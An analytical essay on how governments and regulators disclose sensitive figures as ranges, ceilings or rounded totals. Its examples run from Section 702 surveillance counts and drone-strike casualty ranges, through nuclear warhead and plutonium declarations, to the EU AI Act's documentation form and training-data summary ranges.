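The claim that counting Americans would itself intrude on their privacy has some merit, because an analyst may have to read a stranger's messages or look her up to find out whether she is American, when he would otherwise have ignored her. But many civil liberties organizations supported a single limited sample, which they thought would be "a net gain for privacy" with proper safeguards. Examining a few hundred messages once also seems much less harmful than collecting an unknown number every year.

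However, it is hard to estimate the number of people from a sample of messages, because a thousand messages could come from a thousand Americans or from one American who writes often. ODNI's 2011 refusal was about people, so it was easier to excuse than the later refusals about communications.

### A promise withdrawn

In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, called the amount of incidental collection "one of the biggest open questions" about Section 702. It recommended publishing substitute figures that would give a partial picture.

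Fourteen members of the House Judiciary Committee tried again in April 2016, asking for "simply" a rough estimate. emptywheel's *The Easy Section 702 Surveillance Number James Clapper Can Share* (2016) lists three figures they wanted by May 6:

- the number of telephone communications with one caller in the United States
- the number of upstream internet communications that begin or end in the United States
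- the number of communications of or about Americans that the NSA identifies as such in its routine work

The last figure would have required no new investigation of anyone, because it covers only people the NSA has already identified. It would have been an undercount, perhaps a large one, but it would have given the public a minimum.

Clapper said he was considering "several options", and he personally oversaw an effort by several agencies to produce an estimate. His successor, Dan Coats, told senators in February 2017 that he would make the estimate a priority. In June, Coats announced that there would be no estimate. He called producing one "infeasible" because analysts would have to identify people by hand, which would take their time and intrude further on privacy. He added that he and the NSA's director would welcome advice "if someone out there knows how" to do it acceptably.

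Senator Ron Wyden suggested counting people located in the United States instead of "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. He thought the agencies might find location easier to establish, according to his Senate office's *Wyden Suggests Ways to Estimate Americans Swept Up Under Foreign Surveillance Program*. Email companies also already have this information.

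### Counting without identifying anyone

Kulshrestha and Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton University, accepted Coats's invitation. The agencies have a list of addresses that exchanged messages with their targets, but often don't know where the owners are. Companies such as Google and Microsoft know roughly where their users are. The agencies can't show the companies their list because it is classified, and privacy law generally stops the companies from handing over their users' locations. Kulshrestha and Mayer's method combines the two sets of records without either side showing its own to the other.

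It uses secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties calculate a result together while keeping their data secret. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The agency and the companies create a shared encryption key, and nobody can decrypt anything locked with it unless all of them take part.
2. The agency makes a very large table and puts each address on its list into a slot chosen by a fixed formula. It scrambles the address with a secret number and attaches an encrypted count of the messages collected from or to that address. It fills the empty slots with random data, so the companies can't tell which slots are in use.
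3. Each company in turn runs the addresses of its users in the United States through the same formula and combines them with the matching slots. If an address is on both lists, the slot becomes one the agency can later open. Otherwise it stays unreadable.
4. The last company shuffles the slots and returns the table.
5. The agency counts the slots it can open. It adds up their encrypted message counts without decrypting them, and all the parties then decrypt only the sum.

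Suppose the agency's list has Alice with 12 messages, Bob with 3 and Carol with 40. One company lists Alice as a user in the United States, and another lists Carol and Dave. The result is 2 addresses and 52 messages.

| Participant | What it supplies | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Addresses of non-targets in collected messages, with a message count for each | The two totals |
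| Each company | Addresses it believes people in the United States use | Nothing new about anyone |

In this example, the agency could work out that the two were Alice and Carol, because only 12 and 40 add up to 52. With millions of addresses, this would normally be practically impossible. A dishonest agency could make it easier by entering false counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8, since every combination of those has a different sum. Kulshrestha and Mayer reply that this would break privacy law, and that adding random noise to the totals would reduce the risk. An agency that secretly cooperated with one of the companies could also learn more than the totals, but Kulshrestha and Mayer describe a modification that prevents this. The method can't make anyone supply an honest list, although existing surveillance reports depend on honesty too.

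The test used a 128-core server and four participants, each holding about 4.2 million random strings in place of addresses. The participants' computing times totaled about 24 minutes. The method missed around 8 percent of the true matches, because two addresses sometimes land in the same slot. With twice as many slots per address, it missed about 4 percent. Neither error matters to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is nearer 100,000 or 100 million.

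The real lists would be much longer. Kulshrestha and Mayer guess that the agencies have tens to hundreds of millions of addresses and the companies have hundreds of millions to billions. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of slots, so a billion addresses per company would take the same server about four days, not counting the time to send data between companies. Kulshrestha and Mayer also call the method practical with more than a trillion slots. One such server would need at least eight months for that, so their claim depends on dividing the work among many machines, which the method allows.

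The results would still be estimates. The method counts addresses instead of people, leaves out Americans abroad and counts a message to three people in the United States three times. It also relies on the companies' location data. Wyden and others who had asked for an estimate had already accepted most of these limitations.

The method answers both of Coats's objections, since analysts don't have to identify anyone. The NSA's own sample is better evidence that the inspectors general were wrong in 2012, because nobody had proposed this method then. Legal obstacles remain, so Kulshrestha and Mayer want Congress to set up a pilot program that requires the agencies to take part and limits the companies' legal liability. They suggest publishing an interval if an exact total is too sensitive.

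ODNI's annual counts of targets and searches still don't show how many Americans' messages are in the data. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) says only that foreigners "sometimes" communicate with people in the United States. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the heads of ODNI, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress in November 2026 to restore the lapsed law.

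An intelligence agency can avoid knowing how many Americans' messages it has by never counting them, whereas AT&T can't avoid knowing how many letters the FBI sends it. The agency can then truthfully say it has no figure to publish. A law that calls for an estimate only when one exists, as Congress's 2008 compromise did, gives the agency a reason not to make one.

### The 2016 figures on strikes

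On July 1, 2016, the Obama administration published an estimate about a different secret program. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covered strikes from January 20, 2009, the day Obama took office, through the end of 2015. It left out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which the government considered areas of active hostilities.

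| Figure | January 20, 2009 – December 31, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Strikes | 473 |
| Combatants killed | 2,372–2,581 |
| Non-combatants killed | 64–116 |

These figures, usually called the drone figures, also covered attacks by manned aircraft and raids by special forces, according to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016).

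The government gave an exact number of strikes because it ordered them. It gave deaths as ranges because investigators often couldn't visit the site and, even if they could count the bodies, might not know which of the dead had been fighters. ODNI counted people as non-combatants if there wasn't enough evidence to call them combatants. It denied that officials treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant.

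On these figures, between 2.4 and 4.7 percent of the dead were non-combatants, and a non-combatant died for every four to seven strikes.

ODNI acknowledged that independent groups had much higher estimates, from more than 200 non-combatant deaths to slightly more than 900 over the same period. Even the lowest is at least 1.7 times the top of the government's range, and the highest is nearly eight times the top. Either at least one side is wrong or they are counting different people. An error wouldn't prove bad faith, because an honest estimate, unlike an honest band, can miss the true number.

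ODNI argued that its figures were more trustworthy than those of independent groups because the government had video, informants and intercepted communications that outsiders lacked. The government might therefore know that someone described locally as a civilian belonged to an armed group. ODNI also said that terrorist organizations planted false stories in local media, which some of the independent groups relied on.

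These are good reasons to think that some outside counts are too high, but they don't show that the government classified people correctly. If its totals for everyone killed were right, the number of non-combatants would reach 200 if only about 4 to 5 percent of the people it called combatants were civilians, and 900 if about a third were. An error rate of 4 to 5 percent is modest for judgments made from the air, while a third would be an enormous failure. The non-combatant figure is very sensitive to such mistakes because the group of supposed combatants is more than twenty times larger. A range as narrow as 64–116 is believable only if the government was almost always right about who was a combatant.

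### Why outsiders couldn't check the range

The government published a single range covering nearly seven years of strikes in several unnamed countries. Long War Journal said the countries probably included Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. ODNI also declined to discuss particular strikes.

Independent groups work from individual cases. Suppose researchers had interviewed families in a Yemeni village and concluded that a strike in 2013 killed twelve civilians. From a single total for the whole period, they could learn only that a disagreement existed, not whether the government had counted all twelve as non-combatants, counted them as fighters, or attributed the attack to somebody else. With a figure for each strike, they could have found the disagreement and sent ODNI their evidence. Even separate totals for each country and year would have shown roughly where the two sides differed.

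ODNI also didn't explain how analysts arrived at 64 and 116. The difference of 52 could represent people whose status was unclear or who may not have died. It could also come from adding up the lowest and highest estimates for every strike. Outsiders don't know whether the government considered a number above 116 unlikely or impossible.

Uncertainty about the deaths can explain the width of the 64–116 range, but not the lack of a breakdown by year. If the government was reporting honestly, it could narrow the range only by finding out more about the dead. But it said it had reviewed every strike, so it must have known when and where each one took place and could have published a breakdown immediately.

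There is a plausible case for withholding the countries, since naming one might confirm a secret operation or embarrass a government that had quietly allowed it. The case for withholding the years is weak. Obama had just ordered yearly reports starting with 2016, as the American Society of International Law noted, so the administration evidently didn't think a yearly total was dangerous. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported 53 strikes for that year. The average for the earlier period was about 68 a year, but because ODNI had never broken down the 473 strikes by year, readers couldn't tell whether strikes had risen or fallen since 2015.

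ODNI published no further yearly reports under Obama's order. In March 2019, President Trump revoked the reporting requirement through Executive Order 13862. His administration considered it superfluous because Congress now required the Defense Department to report each year on civilian deaths in its own operations. But Congress's requirement did not cover the CIA, whose strikes were the hardest for outsiders to count.

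## Ceilings and rounded totals for warheads and plutonium

A president ended the yearly drone reports, and presidents and prime ministers have had much the same control over published figures for nuclear weapons. Britain and France have mostly published ceilings. The United States has published exact totals in some years and nothing in others. Nine countries agreed to publish rounded totals for civil plutonium every year.

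### Britain's warhead ceilings

Britain has never declassified the history of its warhead stockpile. In *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021), the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates the size of nuclear arsenals, compiles the figures that successive British governments have announced.

| Year | Total stockpile | Operationally available | On the submarine at sea |
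|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | – | Fewer than 200 | – |
| 2007 | – | 160 | 48 |
| 2010 | No more than 225, falling to 180 by the mid-2020s | – | – |
| 2015 | – | 120 | 40 |
| 2021 | No more than 260 | No longer published | No longer published |

"Operationally available" warheads are on three of Britain's four missile submarines or can be loaded fairly quickly. The others are spares or undergoing maintenance.

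Until 2021, outsiders could combine these figures. Three submarines with 40 warheads each carried all 120 operational warheads, so a stockpile at its ceiling of 225 would have had 105 in reserve. *Going Ballistic*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a limit of eight missiles per submarine, so a fully loaded submarine had about five warheads per missile. Now outsiders know only that the operational number is between 0 and 260. The Federation guessed that it might end up close to 160.

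The size of the 2021 increase depends on the starting point. Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2021) described it as a rise of about 15 percent, from 225 to 260. Pugwash, an international disarmament group, compared 260 with the planned 180 in its *Note on Nuclear Weapon Announcements in the United Kingdom’s Integrated Review* (2021), which makes the rise 44 percent. Both calculations compare ceilings, and the ministry stressed that 260 was "not our actual stockpile".

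Nobody outside government knew the actual size of the stockpile. The Federation calculated that Britain would have had just under 200 warheads by 2021 if it had been cutting steadily since 2010. In a May update to its article, the Federation concluded that the number had never fallen below 225. Reaching 260 would take more than 60 extra warheads in the first case and 35 in the second. Britain was within the old ceiling in both cases, so nobody outside government could tell from the ceiling whether it had made the cuts it promised.

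A ceiling still lets a rival plan for the worst case without guessing. Announcing a false one is risky, because a single reliable count of 230 warheads would have disproved Britain's claim to have "no more than 225." But a government can add warheads up to its ceiling without announcing anything. Britain could have gone from 195 warheads to 225 and stayed within its stated limit. A government can also raise its ceiling, as Britain did in 2021, years before it adds any warheads or without ever adding any.

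A ceiling also depends on when the government stops counting a warhead. In 2013, Britain disclosed that it had disabled some of the warheads marked for reduction but not yet others. The Federation thinks Britain will reach a higher total by bringing such warheads back, since it can't quickly build 50 or 60 new ones. A country that stops counting intact warheads can therefore lower its published figure and still reverse the cut within a few years.

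### Reasons for ending the operational figures

The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* attributed the higher ceiling to "the evolving security environment". It separately justified no longer publishing operational figures, on the grounds that ambiguity complicates a potential aggressor's calculations and makes a first strike less tempting. The government reconfirmed its nuclear policy in 2023.

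This argument is fairly good for the warheads at sea. Defence Secretary Ben Wallace pointed to Russian investment in missile defence, according to the Arms Control Association. A Russian planner who knows that the submarine on patrol carries at most 40 warheads knows the most his defences would have to stop. Without that limit, he has to prepare for more. The argument is weaker for the total stockpile, most of which is not at sea, and Britain kept publishing a ceiling for it.

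BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, thought the government wanted to give its defence planners "wiggle room". The Federation objected mainly that Britain would find it harder to criticise Chinese and Russian secrecy, and harder to show that it was keeping its promises under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits nuclear states to negotiate towards disarmament. At a treaty conference in 2015, British diplomats had cited the cut from 48 warheads per submarine to 40 as evidence of good faith. The foreign ministry replied that the 2021 changes were fully compatible with the treaty. That may be legally right, but Britain can no longer offer evidence like the 2015 figures.

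### France's "fewer than 300"

In 2008, President Nicolas Sarkozy said that France would cut its airborne nuclear weapons by a third, leaving it with "fewer than 300" warheads, half its Cold War maximum. In the translation published by the Acronym Institute, he said France should be more transparent about its arsenal "than anyone ever has been". But his figure was for the arsenal after the cut, and the Jerusalem Post's *Sarkozy* reported that the defence ministry still considered the current number a state secret. The Federation of American Scientists put it at 348.

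His successor François Hollande disclosed in 2015 that France had three sets of 16 submarine missiles and 54 air-launched ones. If each air-launched missile carries one warhead, a total below 300 leaves at most 245 for the 48 submarine missiles, or about five each.

Accounts differ on what Hollande said about the total. NDTV reported "less than 300" warheads, while Schell and Kristensen, in *French nuclear forces*, recorded 300. Collin (2015), who also read the figure as 300, asked whether France had quietly enlarged its arsenal since 2011, when it completed Sarkozy's cut. He was probably reading too much into one word, but the published figures couldn't settle the question because a rounded "300" could stand for 304, which "fewer than 300" rules out.

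According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, President Emmanuel Macron again gave a ceiling in February 2020, when he said that France had under 300 weapons. On March 2, 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, he announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, confirms both decisions. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* calls the increase France's first since 1992.

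Macron justified the increase by citing better enemy defences, new regional powers and the possibility that adversaries might act together. He said only that France was ending disclosure "to put an end to any speculation", as translated in European Pravda's *Macron* (2026). This reason is hard to believe, because outsiders speculate more when they have no number. *France Seeks to Strengthen Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*, from the Polish research institute PISM, soon speculated that France would add several dozen warheads rather than several hundred, partly because of its budget troubles.

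The old ceiling of "fewer than 300" warheads may have become inconvenient. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) gives an estimate of about 290, and from there France could add only nine before exceeding the ceiling. Macron could have announced a higher one, as Britain had, but that would have roughly revealed the size of the increase he was planning.

The French left-wing newspaper L'Humanité (2026) called the decision a real break in transparency. The ministry says in its brochure that France remains committed to "adequate" transparency about its doctrine, organisation, capabilities and modernisation programmes. That information helps outsiders judge when France might use its weapons and what kinds it is building, but it doesn't replace a total. The ministry also maintains that France keeps its forces at the lowest level that international conditions allow, but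 outsiders have much less to test that claim against without a number.

### Exact totals in the United States

The United States has been more open than either, but much less consistent. The table combines the history in the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* with the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

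| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Released the size of the stockpile from 1945 to 1994 |
| 2010 | Released the rest of the history, and continued with updates in the following years |
| About three years under President Trump's first administration | Withheld new totals |
| October 2021 | Released the total for September 2020 |
| Until July 2024 | Released no further update |
| July 2024 | Released the total for September 2023, which was 3,748 |

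The Energy Department said it released the number in 2024 because transparency about stockpiles helps efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce existing arsenals. The same reason presumably applied in the years when the government withheld the number.

An exact total lets outsiders test their methods. The Federation reported in *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* that its estimate of 3,708 warheads was only 40 too low, an error of about 1 percent. That is a good reason to take its other estimates for the United States seriously. If the government had disclosed only a ceiling of "no more than 4,000", the estimate could have been hundreds too low without anyone finding out.

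Exact totals also show small changes. ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024) compared a total of 3,748 warheads with 3,713 for 2021, a rise of 35. If the government had rounded to the nearest hundred, it would have published 3,700 both times.

### Rounding plutonium to the nearest 100 kilograms

Plutonium forms in the fuel of nuclear reactors. A country can separate it from the used fuel and use it in reactors again or in weapons, so its neighbours want to know how much plutonium it has.

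In late 1997, Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted common guidelines for managing plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the text in 1998 as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*. Paragraph 14 commits each government to publish occasional statements of its strategy, an annual statement of its civil plutonium and an annual estimate of the plutonium still in used fuel.

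On the form for civil plutonium, governments are to report national totals "Rounded to 100 kg plutonium with quantities less than 50 kg reported as such". For plutonium in used fuel, they round to 1,000 kg and report quantities under 500 kg "as such".

Japan reported owning 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). If Japan followed the rule and rounded to the nearest 100 kg, the true amount was between 44.35 and 44.45 tonnes. That range is a tiny fraction of the total, but 100 kg is enough for about twelve bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg each. The rounded total is therefore precise enough to show whether Japan is accumulating plutonium faster than its reactors use it, but not to show that enough for one bomb has gone missing.

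Governments have interpreted "reported as such" differently. China used to give small holdings to a tenth of a kilogram. Switzerland reports "less than 2 kg". Belgium reports "not zero, but less than 50 kg" in some categories, which reveals that it has some plutonium, whereas an American company reporting 0–499 orders cannot reveal that it has received any. The United States at first didn't follow the 100 kg rule. Its table for 1997, in a document circulated by the IAEA, rounds separated plutonium to the nearest 1,000 kg.

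Two countries sometimes report on the same plutonium, so readers can compare their figures. Japan has 21.713 tonnes stored in Britain and 14.079 tonnes in France. Britain reports holding 24.1 tonnes for foreign owners and France reports 14.45 tonnes, so both totals are large enough to include Japan's material. Italy is not among the nine governments, but outsiders know that it owns 1.58 tonnes of the plutonium in Britain.

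The guidelines cover only civil plutonium and military plutonium that a government no longer needs for defence, so a country's total doesn't show how much plutonium is in its active weapons programme. Russia and China agreed to count surplus military plutonium only once they have transferred it to peaceful uses. Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes declared are under international safeguards, so readers have to trust the governments about the rest.

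### China's missing reports

China promised less than the others from the start. In its 1997 note, it agreed to publish the strategy statements and the annual total for civil plutonium, but not the estimate for used fuel.

China reported 13.8 kg of civil plutonium for the end of 2010 and 40.9 kg for the end of 2016, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. The 2016 amount was tiny compared with China's military stock, estimated at 2.9 tonnes. The IAEA circulated the report for 2016 in October 2017 (*Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium*, 2017). As of March 2, 2026, China had not submitted a report for any year from 2017 to 2024.

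One missing report needn't mean much, though eight missing years in a row are harder to excuse. The United States never submitted its report for 2023, but included some of the figures in its next one. Britain's report for 2023 was late, but the government had already released the figures itself, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025).

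According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, China began increasing its capacity to produce plutonium shortly before its reports stopped. The foundation calculates that, leaving political risks aside, China could use plutonium from civil plants for about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and about 200 a year from the 2030s. The missing reports aren't evidence that China has diverted any plutonium, but a yearly total would now be far more useful to other countries than it was when China had 40.9 kg.

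Japan still publishes its national plutonium total but has chosen to give less detail. Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material* that since the end of 2022 Japan has combined its figures for the holdings of its two main nuclear operators, which it used to break down by facility and process. Readers can no longer follow the plutonium through each plant.

### Disclosure when a stock begins to grow

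Governments sometimes keep reporting a number after it rises. Griffiths (2003), then a junior minister, told Parliament that British civil plutonium stood at 90.8 tonnes at the end of 2002, and Britain later reported 140.9 tonnes for the end of 2024. The French and Russian civil totals also rose in 2024. The United States published the small rise in its warhead count.

But Britain, France and China each cut back their disclosures while expanding their arsenals or planning to. This makes sense, because a government gets credit for publishing its figures when it is disarming, but publishing them during a buildup gives its rivals a reason to build up too. The public therefore tends to lose access to the figures when they would be most informative.

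The same could happen with any strategic stock, including a state AI project's computer chips. If officials publish a ceiling or a rounded total only as a matter of policy, they can withdraw it when they start buying more. Readers may guess from the silence that the stock is growing, as they can with French warheads, but they won't know how fast. US intelligence agencies can't stop publishing their annual surveillance statistics unless Congress changes the law.

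## Size ranges for AI models in European Union rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires developers of general-purpose AI models to disclose information about them. These models can do many different tasks, and they include the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Two documents from July 2025 use ranges for figures about these models. The Model Documentation Form, which is confidential, covers a model's size and training, and a template for public summaries covers its training data. The ranges in both are meant to protect trade secrets, out of concern that rival companies would use exact figures to copy a developer's methods. The FBI had a different concern, that spies would use exact counts to avoid surveillance.

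### Who gets the exact size of a model

The *Model Documentation Form* belongs to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign as a way of meeting some of their duties under the Act. Three groups can see parts of a completed form:

- the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models
- national authorities, which supervise AI products in each member country
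- downstream companies, which build the model into products of their own

Developers must offer downstream companies the information meant for them without waiting for a request. Officials must ask for information, state the legal basis and purpose, and request only what they strictly need. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. Only the AI Office gets this number to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10^10, which is accurate to within about 0.7 percent. National authorities and downstream companies get one of eight ranges: 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion.

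These ranges get wider as models get larger, unlike the fixed-width ranges in American surveillance reports. Except in the lowest range and the open-ended highest one, the upper limit is two to ten times the lower limit. A company planning to run a model of 50–100 billion parameters on its own computers could work out that it would need roughly 100–200 gigabytes of memory just to hold the model, at the common rate of two bytes per parameter.

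But a company that can download a model can usually find out its exact size. The form's example of a model name, "Llama 3.1-405B", includes the number of parameters. The ranges therefore mainly conceal the size of models that customers can use only over the internet, and those customers don't need to buy hardware to run them.

The Act itself requires developers to give downstream companies "the architecture and number of parameters", according to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. A downstream company could argue that a range is not a number. The developer could reply that the annex requires this information only as part of a "general description", which seems to leave room for a range.

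### Compute, training time and energy

The form treats other figures similarly. Suppose a developer trained a model with 130 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens of text for 80 days, using 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 12,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. The table shows the least precise answers the form would allow for each recipient, except for training time, which is in whole days.

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
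|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 billion | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training tokens | 24 trillion | 20 trillion | – |
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Training time | 80 days | 1–3 months | – |
| Energy | 12,000 MWh | 12,000 MWh | – |

The AI Office also learns how many chip-days the training took on each type of chip. The Office has the strongest reason to want precise figures, since some of the Act's duties depend on a compute threshold. National authorities mostly need the form to check high-risk products that other companies have built on the model, and they probably don't need the exact compute for that.

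It is odd, though, that national authorities get energy use to two significant figures but compute only to the nearest order of magnitude. Energy use rises with compute, so if two developers used similar chips with equal efficiency and reported 15,000 and 45,000 MWh, an authority could infer that the second had used about three times as much compute, even if both had reported 10^25 FLOP. Rounding the compute figure therefore hides it only from people who don't have the energy figure.

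The code's text in *AI Act Documents* requires everyone who receives information from the form to keep it confidential and protect it against hackers. The ranges are still a sensible extra precaution. A popular model might have thousands of downstream companies, some of them competing with the developer, and it would be hard to discover which one had leaked a number.

### Three ranges for training data

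Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must also publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed the code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives developers three ranges for each kind of data.

| Data | Lowest range | Middle range | Top range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Less than 1 billion tokens | 1 billion–10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
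| Images | Less than 1 million | 1 million–1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio | Less than 10,000 hours | 10,000–1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Video | Less than 10,000 hours | 10,000–1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. If a novel contains about 125,000 tokens, that is the equivalent of 8,000 to 80 million novels. The top range has no upper limit, so in the example above, the public would learn only that the developer had used more than 10 trillion tokens, while the AI Office would learn that it had used 24 trillion.

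Two other rules make the ranges harder to compare. The developer reports an estimate, and may leave out datasets that keep changing. And when a company adapts a model that is already on the market, its summary needs to cover only the data used for the adaptation. NVIDIA, for instance, chose the middle range for a version of Nemotron Nano 12B that it had developed from an earlier Nemotron model, so the range may leave out most of the text used to train the finished model.

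### The 2026 study of the first summaries

The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until August 2, 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only a very brief description of the model's training data in the documentation.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four from smaller developers but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but wasn't presented as a summary under the Act.

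They assessed all five documents against 242 criteria. Each criterion concerned one piece of information, such as whether the developer had given its contact details. One researcher scored each criterion as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and another checked the result. They gave more weight to the more important criteria and combined the scores into two percentages, one for "transparency" (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for "usefulness" (whether people could find and understand it).

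The Swiss AI Initiative did best with the summary for its Apertus models, at 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33 and 25 percent, partly because whole sections were missing. Microsoft didn't yet have to publish a summary for Phi-4, because it had released the model in December 2024. The other three summaries scored between 71 and 95 percent on both measures.

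The study is good evidence that a developer can fill in the template properly, since small organisations had done it. It is weaker evidence for the exact scores. The second researcher checked the first one's scores instead of scoring the documents independently, so it isn't very reassuring that they recorded no disagreements. The criteria also follow the template, so the scores mostly show how well a developer answered the template's questions. A developer could score well on training data size by choosing the right range, however wide it was.

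Many more developers have published summaries since. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39 by August 7, 2026. The lab, where two of the study's three authors work, gave them an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries, including some from all six of the developers that had published none in January. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one.

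### Which ranges developers chose

OpenAI reported using "more than 10 trillion tokens" of training text for GPT-5.2, which it put on the EU market in December 2025 (*GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*). It reported the same range for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (*GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*) and for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*). Readers can't tell from this range whether the amount of text doubled, stayed the same or fell over those nine months.

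Meta also chose the top range for its Muse Spark model. But Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports images and video together as "more than 10 trillions tokens", and gives the same answer for audio. The template measures images by number, and audio and video in hours. Outsiders can't convert between these units without knowing how many tokens Meta's software makes from an image or a minute of audio.

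The table's entries for Google and Microsoft come from Maynard's dataset of published summaries, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*. The entries for the other developers, except OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, come from Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

| Developer | Model | Range for text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | More than 10 trillion tokens |
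| Google | Gemini 3 Pro family | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Meta | Muse Spark | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus-70B | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 family | 1 billion–10 trillion tokens |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL | 1 billion–10 trillion tokens |
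| SpeakLeash | Bielik v3 11B | 1 billion–10 trillion tokens |
| Bria AI | Bria 3.2 | 1 billion–10 trillion tokens |

The ranges don't separate one frontier model from another. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark are all in the top range for text, and so is SmolLM3, which has only three billion parameters. SmolLM3's range may be correct, because a developer can train a small model on a lot of text. A reader who already knows that a model is at the frontier can guess its range, and so learns almost nothing from seeing it in the summary.

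The ranges are a little more informative across a wider group of models. In July 2026, Maynard counted six models in the top range, five in the middle and none in the lowest, so knowing a model's range gives a reader about one bit of information.

Some summaries also cover several models at once. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has one set of answers for a family that includes Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A single range for the whole family, even a narrow one, wouldn't help readers compare these models with one another.

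Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, expects pressure for finer ranges as more frontier models enter the top range, which doesn't distinguish 12 trillion tokens from 50 trillion. To separate those totals, the Commission would need something like ranges that double each time, such as 10–20 trillion, 20–40 trillion and 40–80 trillion. Models trained on those amounts would then be two ranges apart, and each developer would still reveal its total only to within a factor of two. Continuing upward by powers of ten wouldn't work, because both totals would fall within 10–100 trillion. The Commission has said it will review the template where necessary, so it could make this change.

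### The Commission's argument and the critics' reply

The European Commission points out that the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" in scope rather than technically detailed, and that takes account of trade secrets. It says that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights. A developer can therefore give a very broad range for the amount of text but must list the top 10 percent of the domain names it scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domain names, whichever is fewer.

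This is a reasonable way to divide the information. An exact total of 24.3 trillion tokens would not help a novelist find out whether a developer trained on her book, but seeing a website of pirated novels on the list would.

Many rightsholders still think the template gives them too little information. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) used its headline to accuse the Commission of caving in to Big Tech, and said the federation had repeatedly asked for more detail. According to Maynard, a coalition of 38 organisations for creators and rightsholders also objected that its members couldn't exercise their rights with so little information. The Law Society Gazette's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warned that the template might disappoint people trying to identify and license particular works.

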